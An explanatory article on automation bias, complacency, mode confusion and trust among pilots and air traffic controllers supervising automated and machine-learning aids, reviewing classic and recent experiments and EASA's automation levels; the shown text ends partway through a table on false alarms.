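# Automation bias, complacency and mode confusion when pilots and air traffic controllers supervise machine-learning systems

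## What does it mean to supervise automation in a cockpit or control room?

Supervising automation means letting a machine carry out part of a task while staying responsible for the result, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots have worked this way with autopilots for decades, and air traffic controllers with computers that track aircraft and warn of conflicts. Those machines follow rules written by engineers, but developers are now testing learned functions for both jobs, which get their behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. Whether people can supervise learned functions well is partly an old question. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long documented how supervisors of conventional automation miss its failures, act on its wrong advice, misread what it is doing and lose the skills they need to take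 over from it.

Supervising automation can mean deciding whether to follow a machine's advice, as it did in a trial by the European research project MAHALO. Italian and Swedish controllers worked simulated traffic, and when two aircraft were on course to come too close, the display showed a machine-generated heading, a new compass direction for one of them to fly. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* reports that the controllers could accept the heading, modify it, or reject it and substitute their own. The simplest of the three display versions showed the heading without giving a reason for it.

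Live traffic would leave little time for that choice. Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, or one nautical mile every four seconds. Under en-route radar control, aircraft must usually stay at least five nautical miles apart unless they are separated by at least 1,000 feet in height. Other aircraft in the area would need attention at the same time.

The heading is an advisory, which is a recommendation or alert that a person may accept or reject. It helps with conflict detection and resolution, which means predicting that aircraft will come too close and finding a change of route, height or speed that prevents it. This kind of trial, in which real operators work with the system in a simulator, is called a human-in-the-loop simulation. The MAHALO researchers also studied strategic conformance, which is how closely a system's solution matches how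 the individual controller would solve the problem.

Suppose the proposed heading points the aircraft at a third one, plainly visible on the radar, and the controller accepts it anyway. That is a commission error: acting on wrong automated advice although other information contradicts it. Now suppose that two aircraft converge, no advisory appears, and the controller overlooks them for that reason. That is an omission error: missing a problem because the automation did not report it. (Controllers can also reject good advice, which has costs of its own.)

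### How the work became monitoring

A pilot's work is to keep the aircraft on a safe path, navigate, talk to controllers and manage the aircraft's systems. On a modern airliner, the autopilot and autothrottle can hold direction, height and speed from soon after take-off. A flight management computer steers the aircraft along a route the crew entered before departure, and at suitably equipped airports the automation can land the aircraft. For much of the flight, the pilots' remaining work is to enter targets, check that the aircraft keeps to them, and be ready to take over. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes today's pilots as always trained to take over if, for example, an automatic landing fails.

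Controllers look after a block of airspace, called a sector, or in a tower the runways and the aircraft near them. They give pilots headings, heights and speeds, mostly by radio. Automation in this job began with handling information. Computers turn radar returns into labelled tracks, pass flight plans between sectors, warn when two tracks converge and propose landing orders, but a person generally still chooses and gives the instructions. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) attributed the pressure for more automation to the need for safety and efficiency (including smaller staffs), the availability of the technology and the wish to support the controller. The pressure persisted despite a very low accident rate because the goal was to have no accidents at all.

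The change of role has caused problems before. When airlines introduced glass cockpits, which replaced dials with computer screens, there was at first a spate of "automation-assisted accidents", according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

### Four stages and the European levels

To call a job "automated" leaves open which part of it the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages that mirror the way a person handles information:

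- acquiring information, or sensing and registering data, as a radar does;
- analysing it, for instance by predicting where an aircraft will be in ten minutes;
- choosing among alternatives, such as a left turn or a climb;
- acting, as when an autopilot turns the aircraft.

A designer can make each stage anything from fully manual to fully automatic, so a tool may do nearly all of the analysis but take none of the actions. Parasuraman and his co-authors reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so they wanted designers to judge a system first by its effect on human performance, and only then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors.

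In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the four stages to sort learned systems into levels. From Level 2A upwards, the systems all choose or act, so the four stages are not enough to distinguish them. EASA therefore separates them by authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

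| EASA level | What the learned system does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports acquiring and analysing information | Full | Predicting an aircraft's path |
| 1B | Supports choosing | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A | Acts, and may choose, under the person's direction | Full | Continuing an automatic landing, which the pilot can break off |
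| 2B | Chooses and acts with some independence under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot |
| 3A | Chooses and acts; the person can override for safety | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones under one operator |
| 3B | Chooses and acts with nobody supervising | None | |

The MAHALO heading belongs at Level 1B because the controller decides. If pressing "accept" also made the system transmit the instruction to the aircraft, the heading would seem to move to Level 2A, which covers automatic execution of a person's choice. The concept paper is slightly inconsistent about this, since it assigns every action at Level 1 to the person in one place but allows some automatic action at that level in another.

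An EASA level also describes the most that a system can do, and it stays the same even if a pilot switches an autopilot on and off or changes its mode many times in one flight. The level therefore gives only a rough idea of what the supervisor is doing at a given moment. The person's role changes most at two boundaries. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the break with existing cockpit automation between 2A and 2B, where the system begins to take the initiative and negotiate over tasks. The step from 2B to 3A matters at least as much for monitoring, because the 3A operator steps in when alerted, so a failure that triggers no alert may go unnoticed.

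EASA is still expanding the scheme. In June, it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and it took comments until August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for systems that process information with no direct user and no link to a decision. It warned in the same paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

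### The errors and states of a supervisor

Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than its possible failures warrant. A pilot who has watched an autopilot level off correctly a thousand times, and no longer looks at the altimeter as the aircraft nears the selected altitude, is complacent even if years pass without harm. Even a pilot who checks as often as anyone reasonably could will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure alone is weak evidence of complacency.

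Automation bias occurs when people rely on automated output instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. For example, a crew might divert to the airport at the top of a computer's list without looking at the weather report on the next screen. Automation bias results in two kinds of errors, omission errors and commission errors.

Relying on an alerting system is different from complying with it. Reliance is assuming all is well while the system is silent. A controller relies on a conflict alert by not searching for converging pairs of aircraft. Compliance is acting when the alert sounds, for example by turning an aircraft at once. If an alert never misses a conflict but often sounds falsely, a controller has good reason to rely on its silence and to check before complying.

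Situation awareness has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A controller perceives two aircraft at the same height, understands that their routes cross, and foresees that they will reach the crossing at the same time. A supervisor who no longer follows the task closely enough to take it over promptly is out of the loop. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a prototype from the European research project HAIKU in which a digital assistant does the repetitive work of a remote control tower, and the controller intervenes when, say, a landing aircraft fails to leave the runway. After a quiet hour, the controller may be out of the loop and need time to work out which aircraft is where.

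Mode confusion, a narrower problem, is a mistaken belief about what state the automation is in or what it will do. For example, a pilot may expect the aircraft to level off at the selected height when the active mode will carry it past that height. The pilot may make this mistake while knowing the aircraft's position and the weather perfectly well. *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, therefore requires automated systems to keep the user informed of their operating mode and intent.

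Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. A pilot with calibrated trust leaves the autopilot alone in smooth cruise and guards the controls during an automatic landing close to the crosswind limit. Experience can upset this match, because a person who has only seen the system succeed has little basis for judging when it might fail. Researchers call it a first-failure effect when people respond worse to the first failure they encounter than to later ones.

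Writers often use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, in which attention plays a central role. Experts showed both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias appeared when decision aids were imperfect, in teams as well as in individuals.

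The overlap is easiest to see in omission errors. A controller who misses a conflict because no alert sounded has checked too little and has also relied on the alert instead of searching. Many commission errors also occur because the controller never looked at the radar track that contradicted the advice. But a controller can also look at that track and still give the advice more weight. Complacency does not describe that case, because the controller checked the evidence but weighed it wrongly. A display that draws attention to the contradicting track might help the controller who never looked at it, but not the one who did.

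### How developers make a learned function

Given stable inputs, conventional software does exactly what its programmers specified. Developers of a learned function specify the goal and the data instead. In supervised learning, they collect examples with the right answers attached, such as traffic situations paired with the instructions controllers gave. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to bring its output closer to those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters according to the rewards and penalties its actions receive. According to SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, MAHALO's developers combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, which uses many-layered networks, and trained their models on controllers' performance, strategies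 and physiological data. With either method, nobody writes down the rule that turns a traffic picture into a heading. Developers can test the model on situations kept out of training, but they cannot read its parameters and list the situations in which it will turn an aircraft the wrong way. They can state an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the system to work and showed that it does, but an error may still lie inside that domain, in some combination of traffic, wind and height that no test included. EASA adds that these systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the model itself, so a list of known errors could also go out of date.

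### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the supervisor's predicament, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long predates these systems and deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable tries to replace the operator with automation, but then leaves that same person the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator is typically left to check that the automation works and to take over when it does not.

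Operators who take over from automation need skills that monitoring does not maintain. Manual skill decays without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when, so an experienced operator who has been monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

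The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation doesn't have that time. Some plants can be shut down while people think, but Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft in flight, which must be kept stable.

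Vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Designers also install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If the computer considers more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If designers installed the computer because human judgement fell short, it is hard to see what the operator would base that judgement on.

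She was discussing decisions that engineers can specify completely, so someone with enough time could at least check the computer's output against its rules. A heading chosen by a machine-learning system can't be checked this way, because there are no such rules. Her remedy was to have the computer use methods and criteria that the operator can follow, at a pace the operator can keep up with, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. This is also harder with machine learning. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* holds that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow such a system's calculations unless its designers add a layer of explanation.

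*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument but no new experiment. Bainbridge states without qualification, and without figures, that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. One study she cites even suggests that operators were not complacent. Ephrath found in 1980 that computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

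## How often do operators miss the failures of a machine that is usually right?

Bainbridge gave no figures to support the argument. Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants whose automation was equally reliable throughout the session caught only 33% of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between higher and lower reliability every ten minutes caught 82%.

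The 40 participants, who were not pilots, flew a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target (a stand-in for flying by hand), pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels right, and monitored engine gauges. An automatic routine detected and handled most gauge malfunctions, but when it missed one, the participant had to notice the abnormal reading and respond.

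The researchers set the routine to detect a constant 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some participants and a constant 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates. The difference in participants' detection appeared after about 20 minutes of automated monitoring, so they seem to have learned during the experiment to leave the gauges alone. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the constant-rate group included people whose routine missed nearly half of the malfunctions.

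When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine was steady or variable. The abnormal readings were evidently easy to see for anyone who looked. In an earlier study, people watched a simulated radar display for conflicts, either unaided or with a computer aid that occasionally failed. The experimenters expected them to do worse with the aid, but they didn't, perhaps because monitoring was their only task.

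Later experiments examined the effects of reliability and workload. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduced a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, cites an experiment in which participants caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people doing the job by hand. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants caught fewer failures when the workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, presumably because only a false alarm puts something on the screen to check.

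### Do professionals do better?

Experts were also complacent in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010, and the two concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Professionals might still watch more carefully than these participants, most of whom had practised for an hour or so.

The best-known evidence from controllers comes from Metzger and Parasuraman (2005). *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* examined Free Flight, a proposal under which pilots would choose their own heading, height and speed and take the main responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers would mostly watch and intervene when necessary. In the study, experienced, fully qualified controllers used an aid that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and reported less mental workload. When it was inaccurate,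 they detected a particular conflict better without it.

That comparison rests on one conflict, too few to estimate a miss rate for controllers in general. But it rules out lack of skill as the explanation, since controllers could find the same conflict when they worked manually. Metzger's doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), covers three simulations with professional controllers. Metzger also recorded eye movements and attributed the poorer detection to where the controllers had been looking.

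Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, studied 16 US controllers using a prototype planning tool on operational equipment. American en-route controllers often work in pairs. The radar controller deals with the aircraft directly, while the data controller plans ahead and coordinates with other sectors. Each participant worked in both positions, under light and heavy traffic, with three kinds of support:

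- paper flight strips and no automation;
- electronic strips that indicated conflicts;
- a conflict probe, which predicts conflicts, with a way to try out a route change before issuing it.

With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar and more at the tool. Situation awareness generally fell, though on some measures it was lowest with the intermediate level of support. Workload rose, although such tools are meant to reduce it, but the controllers had never used this one before and may have needed more practice. Where the expert observers saw a difference in performance, they preferred the more automated conditions. The study is therefore better evidence about where controllers direct their attention than about how many failures they miss.

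Controllers trusted the planning tool least when traffic was heaviest, although its algorithms had not changed, and data controllers put it aside to help their radar colleagues. This seems to contradict the 1993 laboratory experiment, in which busy participants left the task to the automation. I think the most likely reason for the difference is that the gauge routine worked whether or not anyone looked at it, while the planning tool was useful only to a controller with time to consult it.

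### What airline pilots look at

Researchers also recorded where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 airline pilots looked during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with events chosen to make the automation hard to manage. The pilots looked at basic flight parameters, such as speed and height, much more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. At other times they looked at the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

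These priorities are partly reasonable. A pilot can judge from speed and height whether the aircraft is safe now, and many automation problems will eventually affect speed or height. The automation's status matters because it can reveal a problem earlier.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know something without looking directly at it. Gaze records are good evidence of where a pilot looked, but researchers need other measures, such as control inputs or the pilot's own account, to establish what the pilot knew.

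### The first failure

Participants in the 1993 experiment met at least two automation failures every ten minutes, whereas airline pilots may go a whole career without meeting a particular failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. A pilot who flies 25,000 hours with such a system has about a 1 in 400 chance of ever seeing it fail, and if it does fail, the pilot will almost certainly be experiencing that failure for the first time.

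The first-failure effect matters because an experiment that averages over many failures mostly measures people who already know that the automation can go wrong, and so may overstate how vigilant operators would be in service. Researchers can avoid this by giving each participant a single failure, but they then need many participants, because each provides only one hit or miss. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues noted in *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023) that research rarely examines performance, trust and visual attention together in near-perfect systems, even though people will rely on such systems where the stakes are high.

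In one experiment with tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks, the automation failed once during a half-hour session. More participants caught the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Participants also did worse than people who watched for engine malfunctions without automation. Performance also declined over time in a simple vigilance task, so some of the decline may be ordinary loss of alertness.

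Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, simulated air traffic control with automation that detected and resolved conflicts, and made it miss one. Trust in the automation rose with time on task before the failure. The researchers had told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be, and participants were better at catching the failure when it came at a time when they expected low reliability. They reported less workload with automation, but did not use the spare capacity to do their other tasks better.

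A later experiment shows how much the type of help can matter. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested 192 people with two aids, separately and together. One highlighted conflicts and near misses but left the person to resolve the conflicts. The other resolved conflicts itself. Each participant met one failure, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had only the resolving aid:

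| Aids provided | What failed | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

Participants noticed the other aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner when the highlighting still worked. They did much worse when the highlighting failed, and Bowden and colleagues concluded that people had relied too much on it to direct their attention. This result fits poorly with the common view that people cope better with failures when automation does less of the job, because even an aid that only highlights problems can lead people to overlook what it doesn't highlight.

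### The attention account

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people doing manual and automated tasks together give less attention to the automated ones because neglecting a manual task soon has visible consequences, such as a drifting marker or a fuel tank running low. Neglecting an automated task has no visible consequences while the automation works. People therefore shift their attention to the manual work, and when nothing goes wrong, checking the automation even less seems justified.

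People check the automation less when their workload is high, because each check takes time from other tasks. They also check less when its reliability is constant, because nothing interrupts their routine, whereas changing reliability gives them a reason to keep checking. This explanation also fits the delay of about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, since people need some experience of the automation before they stop checking it.

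Professional experience offers little protection, probably because years of work with a reliable system teach operators that checking it rarely finds anything. General instructions to stay alert must overcome that experience, and the 2010 review concluded that training or instructions could not prevent automation bias. That conclusion may need qualifying, because the result on expected reliability showed that telling people when a failure is more likely improved detection.

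Recent evidence links missed automation failures to workload more clearly than to trust. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that either highlighted conflicts or resolved them. The aid handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six. Every three minutes, participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When someone's workload was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the aid had missed. The equivalent figure for fatigue was 1.40.

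Higher trust, however, went with better detection. Participants were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict the automation missed for each point that their trust rose above their own average. In an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had slowed responses, but this did not replicate. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better grasp of when the automation would work. That is plausible with an aid that fails on one conflict in five, because participants can learn from its failures. The finding is less informative about an aid that almost never fails.

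In this experiment, students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with missed conflicts, although they did not resolve significantly fewer. Two airliners meeting head-on at cruising speed would get about three nautical miles closer in that time.

### Is complacency an explanation?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure. They also thought the concept could not be falsified and was too easily stretched to situations it was never meant for. An investigator who infers that a crew was complacent because it missed a failure, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss, has explained nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate on characteristics of performance rather than uncertain states of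 mind.

Some of the research is open to this criticism. Complacency means checking too little, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have often measured it by whether operators missed an error or detected it slowly, without measuring how much they checked.

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued that even an ideal monitor will miss some failures, because a person can look at only one place at a time, and that an ideal monitor should rarely look at a highly reliable source. To show complacency, researchers would need to establish how often a person should check and then show that the person checked less often.

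A simple calculation illustrates how the right rate depends on reliability. Let each check cost *c*, let failures occur at a rate λ per hour, and let an unnoticed failure cost *L* for each hour it lasts. Someone who checks every *T* hours will notice a failure *T*/2 hours after it begins, on average, so the expected cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2.

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*L*). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. A supervisor who checks less often for this reason is doing nothing wrong, but will notice the rare failure later than before.

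Operators under high workload may also stop updating their estimate of an aid's reliability and rely on their earlier judgement, because new information isn't worth the effort of getting it. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises this possibility, but its experiment involved only one task, so the idea remains a conjecture.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the wider criticism in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that these three constructs are not folk models, because a large body of experiments supports them. They also argued that researchers can measure the constructs through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. Their reply is relevant to complacency mainly because it covers trust.

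The 1993 results also count against treating complacency as just another name for a miss. Detection changed when the researchers varied the pattern of reliability and the number of tasks, which gives a prediction that another experiment could contradict. Rational economy is also a strained explanation for why people stopped checking a routine that missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions, although missing one in a laboratory had little consequence for them. Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard of proper checking still applies to individual cases.

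### When better automation leaves more to miss

For safety, the number of uncaught errors matters more than whether the supervisor deserves blame. Suppose, for illustration, that a system's error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 decisions to 1 in 10,000, and that supervisors respond by checking less, so they catch 30% of its errors instead of 80%. Uncaught errors would still fall, from 2 to 0.7 per 10,000 decisions.

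| | Errors per million decisions | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Improved system, same checking | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Improved system, less checking | 100 | 30% | 70 |

The system makes ten times fewer errors, but uncaught errors fall only from 200 to 70, a factor of about 2.9. The improvement is still worth having. But a safety case based on the assumption that people would still catch 80% of errors would predict 20 uncaught errors, which is too low by a factor of 3.5.

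A smaller improvement could increase the number of uncaught errors. If the system's errors only halved, to 500, and the catch rate fell to 30%, uncaught errors would rise from 200 to 350. Even the tenfold improvement could increase uncaught errors if the original supervision had been better. Had people caught 95% of the original system's errors, they would have missed only 50, compared with 70 after the tenfold improvement.

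The catch rates in this example resemble those from 1993, but that experiment compared steady with variable automation, so it didn't measure how far vigilance falls when a system becomes ten times more reliable. Some of the benefit of fewer failures is lost even if no one is careless. In the checking calculation above, the supervisor checks exactly as often as is worthwhile, yet a tenfold drop in failures reduces the total time that failures go unnoticed by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2.

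## When do people follow wrong advice or ignore correct alerts?

Supervisors who have stopped checking an aid may also act on its false reports even when a nearby display contradicts them. Psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA, ran the best-known experiments on this in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues had professional glass-cockpit pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes gave a false warning and sometimes failed without warning.

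### A false fire warning

The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, including EICAS, the screen that shows engine readings and alerts the crew to faults. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. EICAS then gave a false fire warning, and nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

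The pilots knew what they should have done, and some believed they had done it. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), Mosier recounts that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators of fire that they "remembered" but that had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory, and suggests that experience can contribute to it by leading pilots to see what they expect to see. It is also a problem for accident investigators and for anyone who tests supervision by interviewing the supervisors, because a pilot may sincerely report having cross-checked a warning against evidence that was never on the display.

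The automation also failed silently during these flights. It loaded a new altitude wrongly, did not carry out a heading change properly and loaded a wrong radio frequency. The pilots overlooked about 55% of these failures, although the displays showed all of them. The experiment had no group of pilots flying by hand, so it could not show how well pilots would have watched the same readings without automation.

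### The same events with and without an aid

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working with and without a computer aid, using 80 students instead of pilots. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

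There were 100 events. The aid gave correct instructions on 88, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the average results:

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct instructions | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
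| 6 with wrong instructions | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | not applicable |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in this analysis, only one followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

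Students underestimated the aid's reliability but still did not check it enough. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Excessive trust therefore does not easily explain their failure to check, and surveys of how reliable operators think a system is could miss the problem.

The aid also improved overall performance. Students using it gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would stop raising the total once it was wrong or silent on about one event in five. That estimate is rough, partly because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. It also gives every event the same weight,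 although a needless engine shutdown matters more than eleven correctly reported waypoints.

Skitka found no sign that the aid made the work easier. Students in both groups rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort. Those with the aid did not track the target significantly better, despite any attention they saved by not watching the gauges.

### Failing to look or discounting the evidence

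Skitka tested whether people follow wrong advice because they fail to check the contradicting gauge or because they discount it. Seventy students read a scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which differed in how reliable each source was and how far away the nearest airport was.

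On average, the students favoured neither the computer nor the gauges. Most followed whichever was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they were about equally likely to follow either. Some individuals consistently leaned towards one or the other, but these tendencies cancelled out across the group. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check other information, not from discounting it.

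However, the scenario removes much of what makes cockpit decisions difficult. The students could see both readings, with percentages, and had nothing else to do. In flight, someone may assume that a surprising reading has a harmless cause. Aviation Today also raised the possibility that a pilot who has not followed events closely may doubt their own understanding before doubting the machine.

People also seem to follow more wrong advice when they feel less responsible for the task. Students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task with others, which social psychologists call social loafing. Skitka and her colleagues proposed that the same happens when people share a task with a computer. The students answered the questions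 about responsibility after the experiment, though, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

Mosier reports that the professional pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters tried to make pilots feel more accountable, performance did not change significantly, so airlines may not reduce errors simply by holding pilots more accountable. The pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with.

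### A second crew member

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second person also catches the automation's mistakes. In the study, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on the same kind of simulated flight. In each pair, one student tracked the target and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

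Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%).

Two people who rely on the same aid do not miss events independently, because when it gives no alert, both have the same reason not to look. If each had independently missed 31% of events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. A safety analysis that multiplied the two probabilities would therefore overstate the protection a second person adds, predicting about a third as many misses for the crew as for one person. The co-pilot's arithmetic may also have left too little time for monitoring, although real co-pilots are often busy as well.

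In the same experiment, students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions. Telling students that they must verify the instructions was less effective than teaching them about the bias, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors. This may be because trained people can check an instruction they are given, but have no cue to check anything when the aid is silent.

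Even the reduction in commission errors did not carry over to professionals. Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, tested airline crews in a simulated cockpit and found no effect of either the training or the prompts. Automation bias and false memories of evidence for an engine fire both persisted in two-person crews. The best predictors of pilots' performance were their performance on a control leg of the flight and the importance of the event.

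### How misses and false alarms change behaviour

When an aid misses events, people's reliance on it tends to weaken, while false alarms tend to weaken their compliance with its alerts. A controller who knows that the conflict alert misses some conflicts has reason to keep searching the radar. A controller who has answered many needless alerts has reason to respond late to the next one or ignore it.

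The difference could arise simply because false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people learn about them faster and lose more trust because of them. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms.

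Participants complied more with alerts from the miss-prone aid and relied more on the absence of alerts from the aid prone to false alarms, but their trust fell by similar amounts with both. The difference in behaviour therefore does not depend on one type of error being easier to see, and a general fall in trust cannot explain it. A designer could not tell from a single trust score whether operators were likely to ignore alerts or to stop assuming that no alert meant no problem.

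Most detectors have a threshold that trades misses against false alarms, so designers have to decide which error to favour. A conflict alert that sounds whenever two aircraft might come within eight miles will miss fewer conflicts than one set at five miles, but it will sound more often for pairs that would have passed safely. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* favoured extra false alarms because miss-prone systems appeared to harm performance. In that research, an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. The best ratio for another system would depend on how long it takes to check an alert and how bad a missed event would be.

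### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alerts

Lowering the threshold has a large effect on false alarms because real conflicts are rare. Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 is a true conflict, and that a detector catches 99% of true conflicts and falsely alerts on 1% of the other encounters. In 100,000 encounters, it would give these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
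| True conflict | 99 | 1 | 100 |
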